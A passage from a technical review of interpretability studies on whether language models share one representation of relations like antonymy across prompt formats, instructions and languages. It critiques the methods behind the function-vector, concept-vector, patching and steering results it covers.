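In all four models, concept vectors grouped more strongly by relation and less strongly by question type (open-ended or multiple-choice) than function vectors did. In Llama 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same question type had an average similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven relations, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors. Function vectors for the same relation were "nearly orthogonal" between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, although the paper gives no average. Concept vectors grouped by relation across all three formats, but their similarity of 0.55 within a question type is well above the near-zero similarity of unrelated vectors, so they also retain a good deal of information about the format.

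The function vectors do contain the relation, since those from multiple-choice prompts form separate groups for different relations, even though they are all very similar. Opiełka and colleagues therefore describe them as encoding something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than just "antonym".

The gap between formats may arise because the model answers open-ended prompts with a word and multiple-choice prompts with a letter. To test this, the researchers removed the letters from the options and had Llama 70B answer with the word itself. The function vectors for multiple-choice prompts still formed their own group. The control also removed a difference in how the prompts end. The original multiple-choice prompts end with an opening bracket, but the modified ones end with a colon, as the open-ended prompts do.

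The open-ended prompts also have more examples than the multiple-choice prompts, but that is unlikely to be the main cause of the split, because the same researchers had already found it when all prompts had five examples. That earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), compared function vectors in the two Llama models using antonyms, categories and translation. Open-ended prompts in both languages grouped by relation, but multiple-choice prompts for different relations all grouped together.

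The 2025 paper also scored each function vector head on other properties of the prompts, and found the heads particularly sensitive to whether the model has to extract the answer from the prompt or generate it. Switching to a multiple-choice question changes both this and the layout, so the separate group may reflect the different task as well as the format.

### What the earlier paper adds about concept vectors

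In the 2025 experiments, each concept vector was the sum of the outputs of only three attention heads. Vectors from prompts for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice versions. These figures can't be compared directly with the later 0.55, which measures similarity between prompts that share a question type but may differ in relation.

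The best head scored 0.75 for grouping prompts by relation, close to the score of about 0.82 that perfect sorting would give with three relations. For *previous* and *next*, no head scored above 0.16, out of a possible 0.87. The tasks for *next* included continuing a known list (Monday → Tuesday) and finding the item that follows an asterisk in a jumbled sequence. Llama 70B was 98% accurate on the lists and 62% on the sequences, so it can do both without a shared representation that RSA can detect. Opiełka and colleagues take this as evidence that the model lacks an abstract concept of "next". But recalling what comes after Monday and locating a symbol in the prompt are much less alike than antonym prompts in two languages. They have little in common beyond the word *next*, and a model could reasonably treat them as different tasks.

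The number of examples had a large effect on concept vectors. With one solved example, Llama 70B's vectors grouped mainly by surface features. The largest change came with the second example, and both the vectors' stability and the model's accuracy increased up to about five examples. A single example often fits several relations, so it may not be enough for the model to identify a specific one. "Hot → cold" could be a pair of opposites, two temperatures, or the first two words in a list of weather terms.

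The model answered 132 of 300 open-ended prompts incorrectly, but on many of these its concept vector still resembled those for the correct relation. On an antonym prompt, for example, the model may have represented the relation but failed to produce the expected word. These errors are not misrepresentation in Harding's sense, because the activation matches the relation in the prompt and the mistake must arise elsewhere.

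### How different the two sets of heads are

In all four models, none of the five most invariant heads, ranked by RSA, is among the five most causal heads, ranked by average indirect effect. The table shows the overlap for longer lists.

| Model | Heads in total | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Expected by chance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
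| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

The last column comes from a simple calculation. If the two lists were independent random samples of $K$ heads from a model with $N$ heads, each head on one list would have a probability of $K/N$ of being on the other. The expected overlap is then

$$K \times \frac{K}{N} = \frac{K^2}{N}$$

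For Llama 3.1 8B and $K = 100$, this is 10,000/1,024, or about 10 heads.

For the top 10, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.1 heads or less. The zeros in that column show that RSA and patching find different top heads, but two unrelated rankings would also produce zeros, so they do not show that the model separates the two functions. For lists of 100 heads, the overlap is about three to seven times as large as expected by chance, so heads that rank high on one measure tend to rank fairly high on the other, even though the very top heads differ.

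Much of this excess could arise because both kinds of head are concentrated in similar layers, as Opiełka and colleagues found. The chance calculation assumes that they could be anywhere. If both lists were random samples from the same third of a model's heads, the expected overlaps would be three times as large: 29 for Llama 8B (28 observed), 6 for Llama 70B (6 observed), 38 for Qwen 7B (39 observed) and 6 for Qwen 72B (13 observed). Only Qwen 72B's overlap is clearly larger than expected, although the heads may be concentrated in more or less than a third of the model. A better test would be to shuffle the heads within each layer and count how often the shuffled lists overlap as much as the real ones.

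The longer lists also matter less because most heads have an average indirect effect close to zero, so a list of 100 includes many that barely influence the answer. And the results of Pham and colleagues suggest that a head missing from the patching list could still contribute to the answer.

### What nearly orthogonal vectors can share

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for a format-invariant code inside the function vectors. In Llama 70B, three heads ranked in the top 10 for average indirect effect in all three formats. If the model had a single causal code for antonymy, these heads would be the natural place to find it. Their outputs grouped by relation within the multiple-choice format but were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the heads could encode relation and format together, but they argue that if concepts correspond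 to linear directions, a shared concept should raise the cosine similarity between formats. They conclude that these heads have no linearly accessible code that is the same in every format.

This conclusion does not follow, because a large component that differs can hide a smaller one that is the same. Here is an invented example in which each vector has four entries, standing for "antonym", "synonym", "open-ended" and "multiple-choice":

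| Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | (1, 0, 5, 0) |
| Antonym, multiple-choice | (1, 0, 0, 5) |
| Synonym, open-ended | (0, 1, 5, 0) |
| Synonym, multiple-choice | (0, 1, 0, 5) |

Both antonym vectors contain the same component, $a = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, plus a format component five times as long. Their dot product is 1 and each has a length of $\sqrt{26}$, so

$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{26}\,\sqrt{26}} = \frac{1}{26} \approx 0.04$$

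The relation's vectors in the two formats are nearly orthogonal, yet projecting either one onto the direction of $a$ gives exactly $a$. A linear probe or a later layer of the model could decode the relation from the first two entries in both formats without adjustment. The antonym and synonym vectors for the same format have a similarity of 25/26, or about 0.96, which resembles the pattern in the real function vectors.

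Because different relations in the same format have a measured similarity of 0.90, even a relation encoded identically in two formats could produce a low cosine between them. Suppose that every function vector is the sum of a relation part and a format part, that the parts for all relations and formats are orthogonal to one another, and that the lengths of the parts do not vary. The similarity of two relations in the same format is then the format part's share of the squared length, and the similarity of one relation in two formats is the relation part's share. The shares add up to 1, so if the format's share is 0.90, the similarity across formats would be only 0.10, even if the relation part were perfectly invariant. Without a measured average, "nearly orthogonal" could mean 0.10 or 0.00. This matters because in a space with thousands of dimensions, 0.10 is well above the similarity that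 two unrelated vectors would normally have.

Subtracting each format's average vector would distinguish these cases. In the example, the average is (0.5, 0.5, 5, 0) for the two open-ended vectors and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 5) for the two multiple-choice vectors. Subtracting the matching average from each antonym vector leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) in both formats. The table compares this example with a model that has a format component of the same size but separate, orthogonal codes for antonymy and synonymy in each format.

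| Pair of prompts | Shared code, before | Shared code, after | Separate codes, before | Separate codes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, different format | 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Different relation, same format | 0.96 | −1 | 0.96 | −1 |
| Different relation, different format | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Before the subtraction, the two models are almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, the similarity between formats is 1 if they share a code and 0 if they do not. The test would work the same way with seven relations, except that the similarity between different relations would be about −0.17 instead of −1. Opiełka and colleagues do not report this test. They separated heads that matter in every format from heads that matter only for multiple-choice questions, but this does not remove the format component from the heads common to all formats.

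A low similarity after subtraction would be much stronger evidence for the paper's conclusion, though not decisive, because the subtraction removes only what a format adds equally to every relation. If the multiple-choice format rotated the code for each relation, the similarity would stay low, and later layers would have to read the relation differently in each format. A high similarity would show that function vectors include a stable code for the relation, even though the vectors as a whole change with the format. The paper's cross-format patching gives some reason to expect a high similarity, because head outputs from multiple-choice prompts can help the model answer open-ended ones.

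*The imposters among us*, a forum post about function vectors in Llama 3.2 3B, gives an example of this geometry using twelve tasks of the form "name the month $k$ months later". A common component makes up 80–95% of the vectors, and the value of $k$ adds a correction to it. The differences between the vectors are still 9 to 16 times as large as the variation between prompts. Vectors can therefore be very similar overall and still differ reliably in a small part that depends on the task.

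Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used facts such as countries and their capitals to find the 73 directions in Llama 3 8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream that were most closely associated with the answers. When they patched only these directions from a working prompt into one with shuffled answers, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 60.5%, compared with 66.0% on the working prompts. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect on accuracy. When they compared five relations in three layouts, prompts grouped mainly by relation within the 73-direction subspace, while the remaining dimensions kept more information about the layout.

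This matches the pattern in the invented example, but it is weak evidence about antonyms. Tang and colleagues patched layer 30 of 32, where the model may already have worked out the answer, and they chose the directions using the output vectors of the correct answers. The subspace could therefore encode the answer *Paris* instead of the relation "capital of". Prompts about capitals would still group together because their answers are all cities, but the answers to antonym prompts don't share a type like this. The study also didn't test a multiple-choice layout.

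Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to what a vector does. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) extracted vectors for 12 tasks, including antonyms, from eight templates per task in six models. Each vector was the average residual stream on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf then tested whether a vector from one template worked on another. The task alone explained 40–58% of the variation in success, and the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. Many pairs with a similarity above 0.80 transferred badly.

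These templates differ less from each other than open-ended and multiple-choice prompts do. Each one names its task, as in "antonym(X) =", so the vector did not have to supply the relation by itself. This may partly explain why its exact direction mattered so little. Nadaf also cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induced the same behaviour. Two antonym vectors at right angles could likewise have the same effect on the model, whether or not they share a component.

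The same reasoning applies to another finding in the 2026 paper, that function vectors and concept vectors are orthogonal even within one format. Opiełka and colleagues infer that the model divides task information between an abstract subspace and a format-specific one. But the two vectors are sums over different heads, and unrelated directions in such a large space are nearly orthogonal anyway.

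RSA has the same limitation when it is used to select heads. In the four-vector example, the two same-format pairs are the most similar, followed by the two same-relation pairs and then the remaining two. This ordering gives a score of exactly 0, even though the relation can be read perfectly in both formats. RSA therefore selects heads whose output is dominated by the relation, and it can miss heads that encode the relation invariantly alongside a stronger signal. Some function vector heads may be of this kind, in which case the heads with causal effects and the heads with invariant codes would overlap more than the rankings suggest.

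### Choosing and scoring heads on the same prompts

Opiełka and colleagues ranked attention heads by how well each head's output grouped the 1,050 prompts by relation. They then compared concept vectors with function vectors on the same measure and apparently the same prompts, since the paper describes no separate set for evaluation. This procedure favors concept vectors, which explains part of the difference in scores. In the comparisons for the two smaller models, each vector comes from a single head. The concept vector must then score at least as high as the function vector, because it comes from the highest-scoring head in the model.

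The procedure raises the score but does not guarantee a high one, and it does not force concept vectors to contain less information about question type. With so many prompts, random variation alone is also unlikely to produce clear groups for seven relations. A more serious concern is that the chosen heads may work well only for these words and layouts. To test this, researchers could select heads using some of the relations and score them on the others, or select them without the French prompts and check whether they still group French antonyms with English ones. The steering experiments used new prompts, so they provide a partly independent check.

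A head could also group many of the prompts correctly without encoding any relation, by responding to the part of speech of the example words. The past-tense prompts contain verbs, the plural prompts contain nouns, and many of the antonym prompts contain adjectives. These differences remain when the prompts are translated into French or converted to multiple choice, and new prompts with the same kinds of words would have them too. The 2025 finding that vectors group by surface features after one example, and by relation after several, is some evidence against this explanation, since a single past-tense example already contains two verbs. But seeing more words could also make their part of speech easier to detect.

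Comparing antonyms with synonyms would again be a stricter test. The 2026 paper includes both relations but gives no separate score for distinguishing them. The best version of the experiment would use the same input words for both relations in all three formats, so that *big* leads to *small* in one prompt and to *large* in the other. If a head still grouped *big → small* with *grande → petite* and separated both from *big → large*, the type of word could not explain the grouping.

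## Do instructions, examples and other languages use the same representation?

Opiełka and colleagues varied the question type and the language, but all their prompts taught the relation through solved examples. A prompt can instead name the relation in an instruction, as Pham and colleagues' prompts did. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions and examples produce the same function vector.

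### Function vectors from written instructions

Todd and colleagues found their heads by repairing prompts whose answers they had shuffled. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with text that gives no information about the task. They used three kinds of replacement, matched to the original instruction in approximate length and in how probable the model finds the text. These are examples for the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term":

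| Kind of replacement | Example |
|---|---|
| Random tokens, each about as probable as the original one | cabbage(path_info === |
| The beginning of a real text | The adult cattle egret |
| An instruction for another task | Provide the plural version |

The third kind still indicates that there is a task, so a head can repair the prompt only by supplying the right task. With the other two, a head might also help by signalling that the model should perform some task. All three kinds selected nearly the same heads, and the researchers averaged the results.

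The rest of the procedure follows Todd and colleagues. Llama 3.1 405B wrote candidate instructions from solved examples, and Davidson and colleagues kept the five that worked best for each of about 50 tasks, including antonyms and synonyms. They then built each task's instruction vector from the 20 attention heads with the largest average indirect effects across tasks.

Instruction vectors raised average zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but they recover only part of what an instruction does. The instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 8% with no instruction and 85% with one of the five best instructions. Instruction vectors also did poorly on prompts with shuffled examples, although vectors from solved examples work well on such prompts.

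### Few shared heads, but more than chance

In the Llama 3.2 3B models, seven of the 20 heads selected with instructions were also among the 20 selected with examples, and in the Llama 3.1 8B models, four were. The counts were the same for the base models and the versions trained to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models use mostly different heads for the two kinds of prompt.

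The overlap is still much larger than chance would produce. Two random lists of 20 heads would share $20^2/672 \approx 0.6$ heads on average in the 3B models and $20^2/1{,}024 \approx 0.4$ in the 8B models. Even if both lists were drawn at random from the same third of the model, they would share only 1.8 and 1.2 heads on average.

Some of the difference between the lists may come from how the researchers corrupted the prompts. Example prompts with shuffled answers still show what kind of word the answer should be, but an instruction prompt that begins with "The adult cattle egret" does not. A head that supplies only the kind of word expected could therefore score well with instructions and badly with examples, even if the model used the same representation of antonymy for both.

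The scores are also averages over many tasks, so the overlap for antonyms alone could be larger or smaller. In the shared heads, the outputs for instructions and examples became more alike in later layers, but they were less alike than the outputs for short and long instructions.

### Adding both vectors

If the two vectors carry different information, adding both should help more than adding either one alone. It did in three of the four main models, all except the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. However, adding two vectors also changes the residual stream more, so Davidson and colleagues ran a control that added the same vector twice. This sometimes worked about as well as adding both, or better.

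A toy example with two-number vectors shows why the control matters. Suppose a later layer applies the antonym relation only when a vector's first number is at least 2. If the example vector and the instruction vector are both (1, 0), neither is enough alone, but their sum, (2, 0), is. Doubling the example vector also gives (2, 0), so the gain from adding both vectors would not be evidence that they differ.

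Doubling a vector was less competitive when the researchers chose the best layer for each model, and when they tested a vector on the kind of prompt it did not come from. Some of the gain may therefore come from complementary information. That information could be about the form of the answer, so it would not necessarily mean the model has two codes for the relation.

### Mixing heads and activations

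A function vector depends on which heads are used and which prompts their outputs are averaged over. Davidson and colleagues selected heads with instructions and averaged their outputs over example prompts, then did the reverse. Both kinds of mixed vector were less accurate than the ordinary ones, but the loss was usually smaller when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples. They conclude that the heads used for instructions play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads used for examples contribute less to following instructions.

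They support this with the heads' causal effects. The table shows how many percentage points patching one head added to the probability of the right answer, averaged over the 20 selected heads.

| Model | Example prompts, example heads | Example prompts, instruction heads | Instruction prompts, instruction heads | Instruction prompts, example heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
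| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

Instruction heads have a larger effect on example prompts than example heads have on instruction prompts, for example 0.37 against 0.19 in the last row. But the best heads for example prompts also have much larger effects than the best heads for instruction prompts. Relative to the best heads for each kind of prompt, the example heads transfer better. They achieve 28–50% of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts, while the instruction heads achieve only 16–25% of the example heads' effect on example prompts.

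Davidson and colleagues argue that the asymmetry can't be explained by heads generally having larger effects on example prompts, because the median head has a larger effect on instruction prompts. But the median effects are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than those in the table, so they reveal little about the heads that matter. The two mixtures still differ in accuracy, but this could be because example prompts produce a stronger task signal in whichever heads the researchers record.

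Another experiment suggests that the later layers may be able to use either kind of signal. Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from models trained to follow instructions and added them to the corresponding base models. Accuracy rose almost as much as in the trained versions for three base models, but little or not at all for the Llama 3.2 models. A base model can therefore respond to an instruction vector that it does not readily produce itself. Training may mainly have changed how the model turns an instruction into the task signal.

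Davidson and colleagues did not find a common representation using function vectors, but they note that this does not prove that none exists.

### Heads that name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more sharing by looking for a different kind of head. They passed each head's output through the logit lens and checked it against a list of words that describe the task, such as *opposite*, *opposing* and *reverse* for antonyms. They call a head a lexical task head if its ten highest-scoring tokens include a word from the list in at least 10% of the prompts of a given style.

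In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over instruction prompts or over example prompts, scaled them up, and patched them into zero-shot prompts. The two averages improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not have the same effect. Depending on the task, these heads accounted for 10% to 90% of the model's performance.

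The 73% and the smaller overlaps that Davidson and colleagues found measure different things. Yang and colleagues select heads separately for each task, based on whether they produce words with a particular meaning. A head that represented antonymy without promoting a word like *opposite* would not count, even if its outputs differed greatly between the two styles. The result therefore shows that the two styles share a component, but not that they share most of the task representation. Yang and colleagues also describe lexical task heads as only part of the mechanism and distinguish them from function vector heads.

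Results from example prompts are more informative than results from instructions. An instruction may contain the word *antonym* or *opposite*, so a head could produce a related word by copying that word's meaning. A list of pairs such as "hot → cold" doesn't name the relation, so if a head's output decodes to *opposite*, the model has probably inferred the relation from the pairs.

Two prompts can also use the same head without sharing a representation. One head in layer 13 of the Llama model produces *opposite* and *reverse* on an antonym prompt but *multiple* on a prompt that asks for plurals. The head's output identifies antonymy, so counting shared heads cannot show whether two prompts share a representation of it.

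Yang and colleagues use these heads to explain why wording affects accuracy so much. The Llama model's accuracy on antonyms varied fourfold between prompts, even with the same set of words. Across tasks, prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads and made their outputs stronger, as measured by the length of the output vectors. Adding examples generally had the same effect, and in 14 of the 17 tasks the number of active heads or the strength of their outputs rose with accuracy. Artificially strengthening the outputs fixed some of the prompts that had failed.

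Wording may therefore change the strength of a representation without changing its direction much. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so the representation would look stable even when it was too weak to produce the right answer.

The model can also fail when the examples in a prompt suggest a competing task. One prompt paired *Siri* with *Apple* and *Hwasong-6*, a missile, with *North Korea*, and ended with the *Bluesmobile*, a car from a film. The intended answer was the manufacturer, *Dodge*, but the model answered *America*. Ambiguous examples like these weakened the heads for "producer" and strengthened those for "country".

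### Do examples store a task or an output template?

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang argue that the examples in a prompt give the model a template for the output, such as "one word" or "a word, a space and the same word again", rather than an abstract task. In their account, the model stores this template across the tokens of the examples.

In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B Instruct five solved examples of one task and replaced some of its activations with averages from prompts for another task. The transfer counted as successful if the model then performed the other task on the new input. Replacing the activation at a single position didn't work in any of the 28 layers. For one pair of tasks, replacing the activations at all the example tokens at layer 8 made the model write a word in capitals instead of repeating it in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing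 only the activations at the example outputs worked in 94%, and replacing only those at the inputs never worked.

This success was unusual. Cheng and Zhang tested eight tasks, which gives 56 ordered pairs, and only seven pairs reached 50%. They report an average of 16.7%, although the results they list for the individual pairs average about 12%. Most of their evidence for templates comes from comparisons like these:

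| Activations from | Prompt with examples of | Transfer | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Repeating a word | 96% | 50 |
| Capital letters | Capital letters followed by a full stop | 0% | 10 |
| Word length as a digit | Word length as a word | 0% | 10 |
| Repeating a word | Repeating a word with a comma between | 90% | 10 |
| Sentiment, *positive* or *negative* | Sentiment, *good* or *bad* | 100% | 20 |
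| Antonyms | Each of the seven other tasks | 0% | 10 per task |

The result with the full stop is weaker evidence for templates than it appears, because the operation is the same and only the punctuation differs. The model was already writing words in capitals before the patch, so the test cannot show whether the operation transferred. The 0% means that the patch did not make the model drop the full stop, which is compatible with a shared code for "write in capitals" and a separate code for punctuation. An extra token after each answer could also misalign the patched activations with the prompt. In a control experiment, shuffling the positions lowered transfer from 95% to 55% even for the most successful pair.

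The zeros for antonyms are also hard to interpret, because some of those transfers could not have succeeded. The model had to apply the patched task to the input already in the prompt, and two of the other tasks use numbers or sequences such as "A B A B A", which have no antonyms. Four use common words, many of which have no clear opposite. Only the sentiment task uses words suited to the test, such as *happy* and *terrible*, and it had just ten trials. With no successes in those trials, the same kind of 95% confidence interval that the paper uses runs from 0 to about 28%.

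Patching into antonym prompts is a fairer test because any adjective can be put in capitals or repeated. Activations from the capitals, repetition, first-letter and word-length tasks never overrode the antonym examples. The template account does not obviously predict this, since an antonym and a word in capitals are both single words. Cheng and Zhang say they cannot rule out that the model reasons abstractly and then converts the result into an output template.

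### Why the zeros need not contradict earlier results

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. each changed the model's task with a single vector, which seems to conflict with Cheng and Zhang's failure to do so at any single position they tried. The most important difference is probably where each study intervened. The two earlier studies intervened at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer and has already gathered information from all the examples. Cheng and Zhang tried the last token of an example, a separator and the first token of the new input, but not the last token of the prompt.

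*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) supports this explanation. It extracted function vectors from different tokens of eight-example prompts and added them to zero-shot prompts. In Qwen3 models, the effective vectors came mainly from key colon tokens, such as the last colon before the answer. A vector from elsewhere in the prompt could contain information about the task in a form that the model can't use at the final position.

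The competing examples also matter. A zero-shot prompt contains no competing task, and shuffled answers do not consistently demonstrate one. Cheng and Zhang's prompts contained intact examples of another task, so after they replaced one activation, the later layers could still use information about the old task from all the other example tokens. Replacing all of these activations removes that competition, and at layer 8 it is close to giving the model a new set of examples. This explanation is also consistent with the gradual experiment, in which replacing ten output positions gave 10% transfer and replacing all of them, about 19, gave 90%.

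Competition cannot fully explain the difference, because Hendel and colleagues overrode intact examples by patching the last token. Averaging over many prompts, which Cheng and Zhang suggest is why function vectors work, does not explain it either, because Cheng and Zhang averaged over ten prompts in their own experiments and Hendel and colleagues used one set of examples at a time.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

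The strongest evidence that different languages share a representation of antonymy comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model gives the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese.

They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They traced which features contributed to the answer, grouped features with related meanings, and then tested the groups by changing them in the original model. The groups fell into three parts, and the researchers could change each part separately:

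| Part | Location of the features | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation (antonym) | Middle layers, last token | Synonym features | A synonym of *small* in the language of the prompt |
| Operand (*small*) | Early layers, the token for *small* | Features for the heat of *hot* | An antonym of *hot* in the language of the prompt |
| Language | First few layers, last token | Features for another language | The opposite of *small* in that language |

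The synonym features came from an English prompt but still produced synonyms in French and Chinese. If the antonym features had encoded both the relation and the language, as some function vectors encode both the relation and the question type, the swap would probably have disrupted the language of the answer too.

The swap required strong intervention. The researchers suppressed the antonym features and set the synonym features to six times their strength in an ordinary synonym prompt. The answer changed at about four times the ordinary strength in all three languages. The similar thresholds support a shared mechanism, but they do not show that normal levels of these features would be enough to determine the relation.

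The three languages also did not share every feature. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only ten were important enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every language. The features for "say large" were more directly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones. Lindsey and colleagues describe the representation as multilingual with English as the default.

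The researchers say the antonym features turn *small* into *large* partly by changing where attention heads attend. This resembles the possible link between function vectors and antonym heads, in which a task signal directs a head to the input word. However, the method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it could not trace this step. They also say their diagrams give a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The antonym experiment is a successful case with one adjective, so it shows that a shared code can exist but not how often the model uses one.

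### Later work on sharing across languages

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the antonym case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 54 prompts in nine languages. They traced individual MLP neurons, without a learned dictionary of features. They found neurons for the language, the concept and its attribute, but no single neuron for the antonym relation. The relation could be spread over many neurons, or attention heads could carry it. In the same model, Yang and colleagues found attention heads whose outputs decode to *opposite*.

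Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) examined whether a shared representation depends on the dominance of English in the training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, they trained small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. In the 12-layer models, middle-layer features tended to be active in several languages, while early and late features were more specific to one. A model trained without any English had the same pattern, so the shared features are unlikely to be simply English features reused for other languages. This is weaker evidence about relations, because a feature that encodes the concept of size, rather than a relation, would also be active in every language.

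The overlap between languages also depends on the amount of text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, compared the features active in English and French versions of the same paragraph. The overlap was usually greater for the last sentence than for the first. For unrelated paragraphs it was usually smaller, so the increase for translations probably reflects their shared meaning. A test with one short sentence, like the one about the opposite of *small*, may therefore underestimate how much two languages share in longer texts.

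Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) studied translation, another relation between words, in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*. They extracted function vectors from prompts that translate English into one language. In three models, these vectors also raised the model's ranking of correct translations into other languages, and vectors for different target languages shared most of their top heads. The vectors seem to carry a general signal to translate that does not fully determine the target language. This resembles the separation of operation and language in Claude, although a higher ranking does not mean that the model would produce the right word.

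For grammar, how much sharing appears across languages depends on the measure. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the attention heads that make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages. The heads were broadly similar across languages with verb agreement when the score contrasted the correct verb form with an incorrect one, but only partly shared when the score measured just how strongly the model predicted the correct form. A contrast cancels anything that raises both forms equally, including much of what is specific to a language. Average indirect effects use the probability of the right answer without such a contrast, so they may make the heads for antonymy look more specific to a format than they are.

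### What each study changed

These studies disagree partly because they use different standards for what counts as the same task.

| Study | What differed between prompts | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Opiełka and colleagues | Question type or language, always with solved examples | Directions of summed head outputs |
| Davidson and colleagues | Solved examples or a written instruction | Heads with the largest causal effects over many tasks |
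| Yang and colleagues | Solved examples or a written instruction | Heads whose outputs decode to words for the task |
| Cheng and Zhang | The operation, the labels or the form of the output | Whether patched activations override the examples |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Language, always with the relation named | Active features and the effects of swapping them |

Cheng and Zhang count a prompt as a different template if a full stop is added to the answer, while Davidson and colleagues would treat both versions as the same task. Lindsey and colleagues used nearly the same sentence throughout and changed only its language, so their result does not show whether the antonym features would be active after a list of solved pairs or in a multiple-choice question.

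Researchers could test this by inserting the synonym features from the English instruction into open-ended and multiple-choice prompts that teach antonymy through examples. If the model switched to synonyms every time, a single representation of the operation would control its answers across all these formats. If it switched only when the prompt named the relation, the representation would be shared across languages but specific to instructions.

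## Does a steering vector taken from one format work in another?

Opiełka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the outputs of attention heads. They took a vector from antonym prompts in one format and checked whether adding it to a prompt in another format made the model answer with an antonym. This tests stability more directly than comparing the vectors' directions, because later layers may respond the same way to two vectors even if their cosine similarity is low.

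### How the test works

Steering requires a vector $v$, a layer $\ell$ and a dose $\alpha$. While the model processes a prompt, the researchers multiply the vector by the dose, add it to the residual stream at the last token, and let the remaining layers run:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Each relation has one function vector and one concept vector per format. Each vector is the sum of the chosen heads' average outputs over 50 prompts.

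Opiełka and colleagues steered prompts that contain two competing tasks. One example from their conference poster is "rich → poor, pretty → ugly, funny → boring, fast → rapide, strong → fort, start →". Three pairs of opposites come before two French translations, and without steering the models tend to continue translating. Steering is meant to make the model answer *end*, the opposite of *start*. These prompts are open-ended and the opposites are in English, so a vector from open-ended English prompts matches their format, while vectors from French or multiple-choice prompts do not.

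The main measure is the change in the probability of the expected answer $y$, averaged over 100 prompts for each relation:

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{after}}(y) - P_{\text{before}}(y)$$

If steering raises the probability of *end* from 0.10 to 0.45, $\Delta P$ is 0.35.

To compare the model's predictions for all possible next tokens, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

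$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $q$ is the model's prediction after steering with the matching vector, and $p$ is its prediction after steering with a vector from another format. Suppose the matching vector gives *sweet* a probability of 0.6, its French equivalent *sucré* 0.2 and everything else 0.2. If the French vector swaps the first two probabilities, the divergence is 0.2 ln(1/3) + 0.6 ln 3, or about 0.44. If it gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead, the divergence is about 0.03.

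Low divergence alone does not show that a vector works across formats. Two vectors with no effect would leave the same prediction in place and have a divergence of zero, so the measure is biased towards weak vectors. Divergence is informative only together with $\Delta P$.

The researchers chose the dose and the number of heads separately for each model, using antonym prompts. They tried doses from 1 to 15 and from 1 to 50 heads, and kept the combination with the largest average effect across formats. The best dose was 10 in three models and 15, the largest they tried, in Qwen 2.5 72B. The best number of heads was one in Llama 3.1 8B, three in Qwen 2.5 7B and five in the two large models. They used the same settings for the other six relations, so only the antonym results come from settings tuned on the relation being tested.

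### The opposite of "salty"

One of the prompts ends with *salty*. Without steering, Llama 70B gives 49% probability to *sa*, the beginning of the French translation *salé*, and 2% to *sweet*. The table shows the tokens whose probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | *sweet* +56, *fresh* +16, *bland* +6 | *sweet* +49, *fresh* +8, *bland* +3 |
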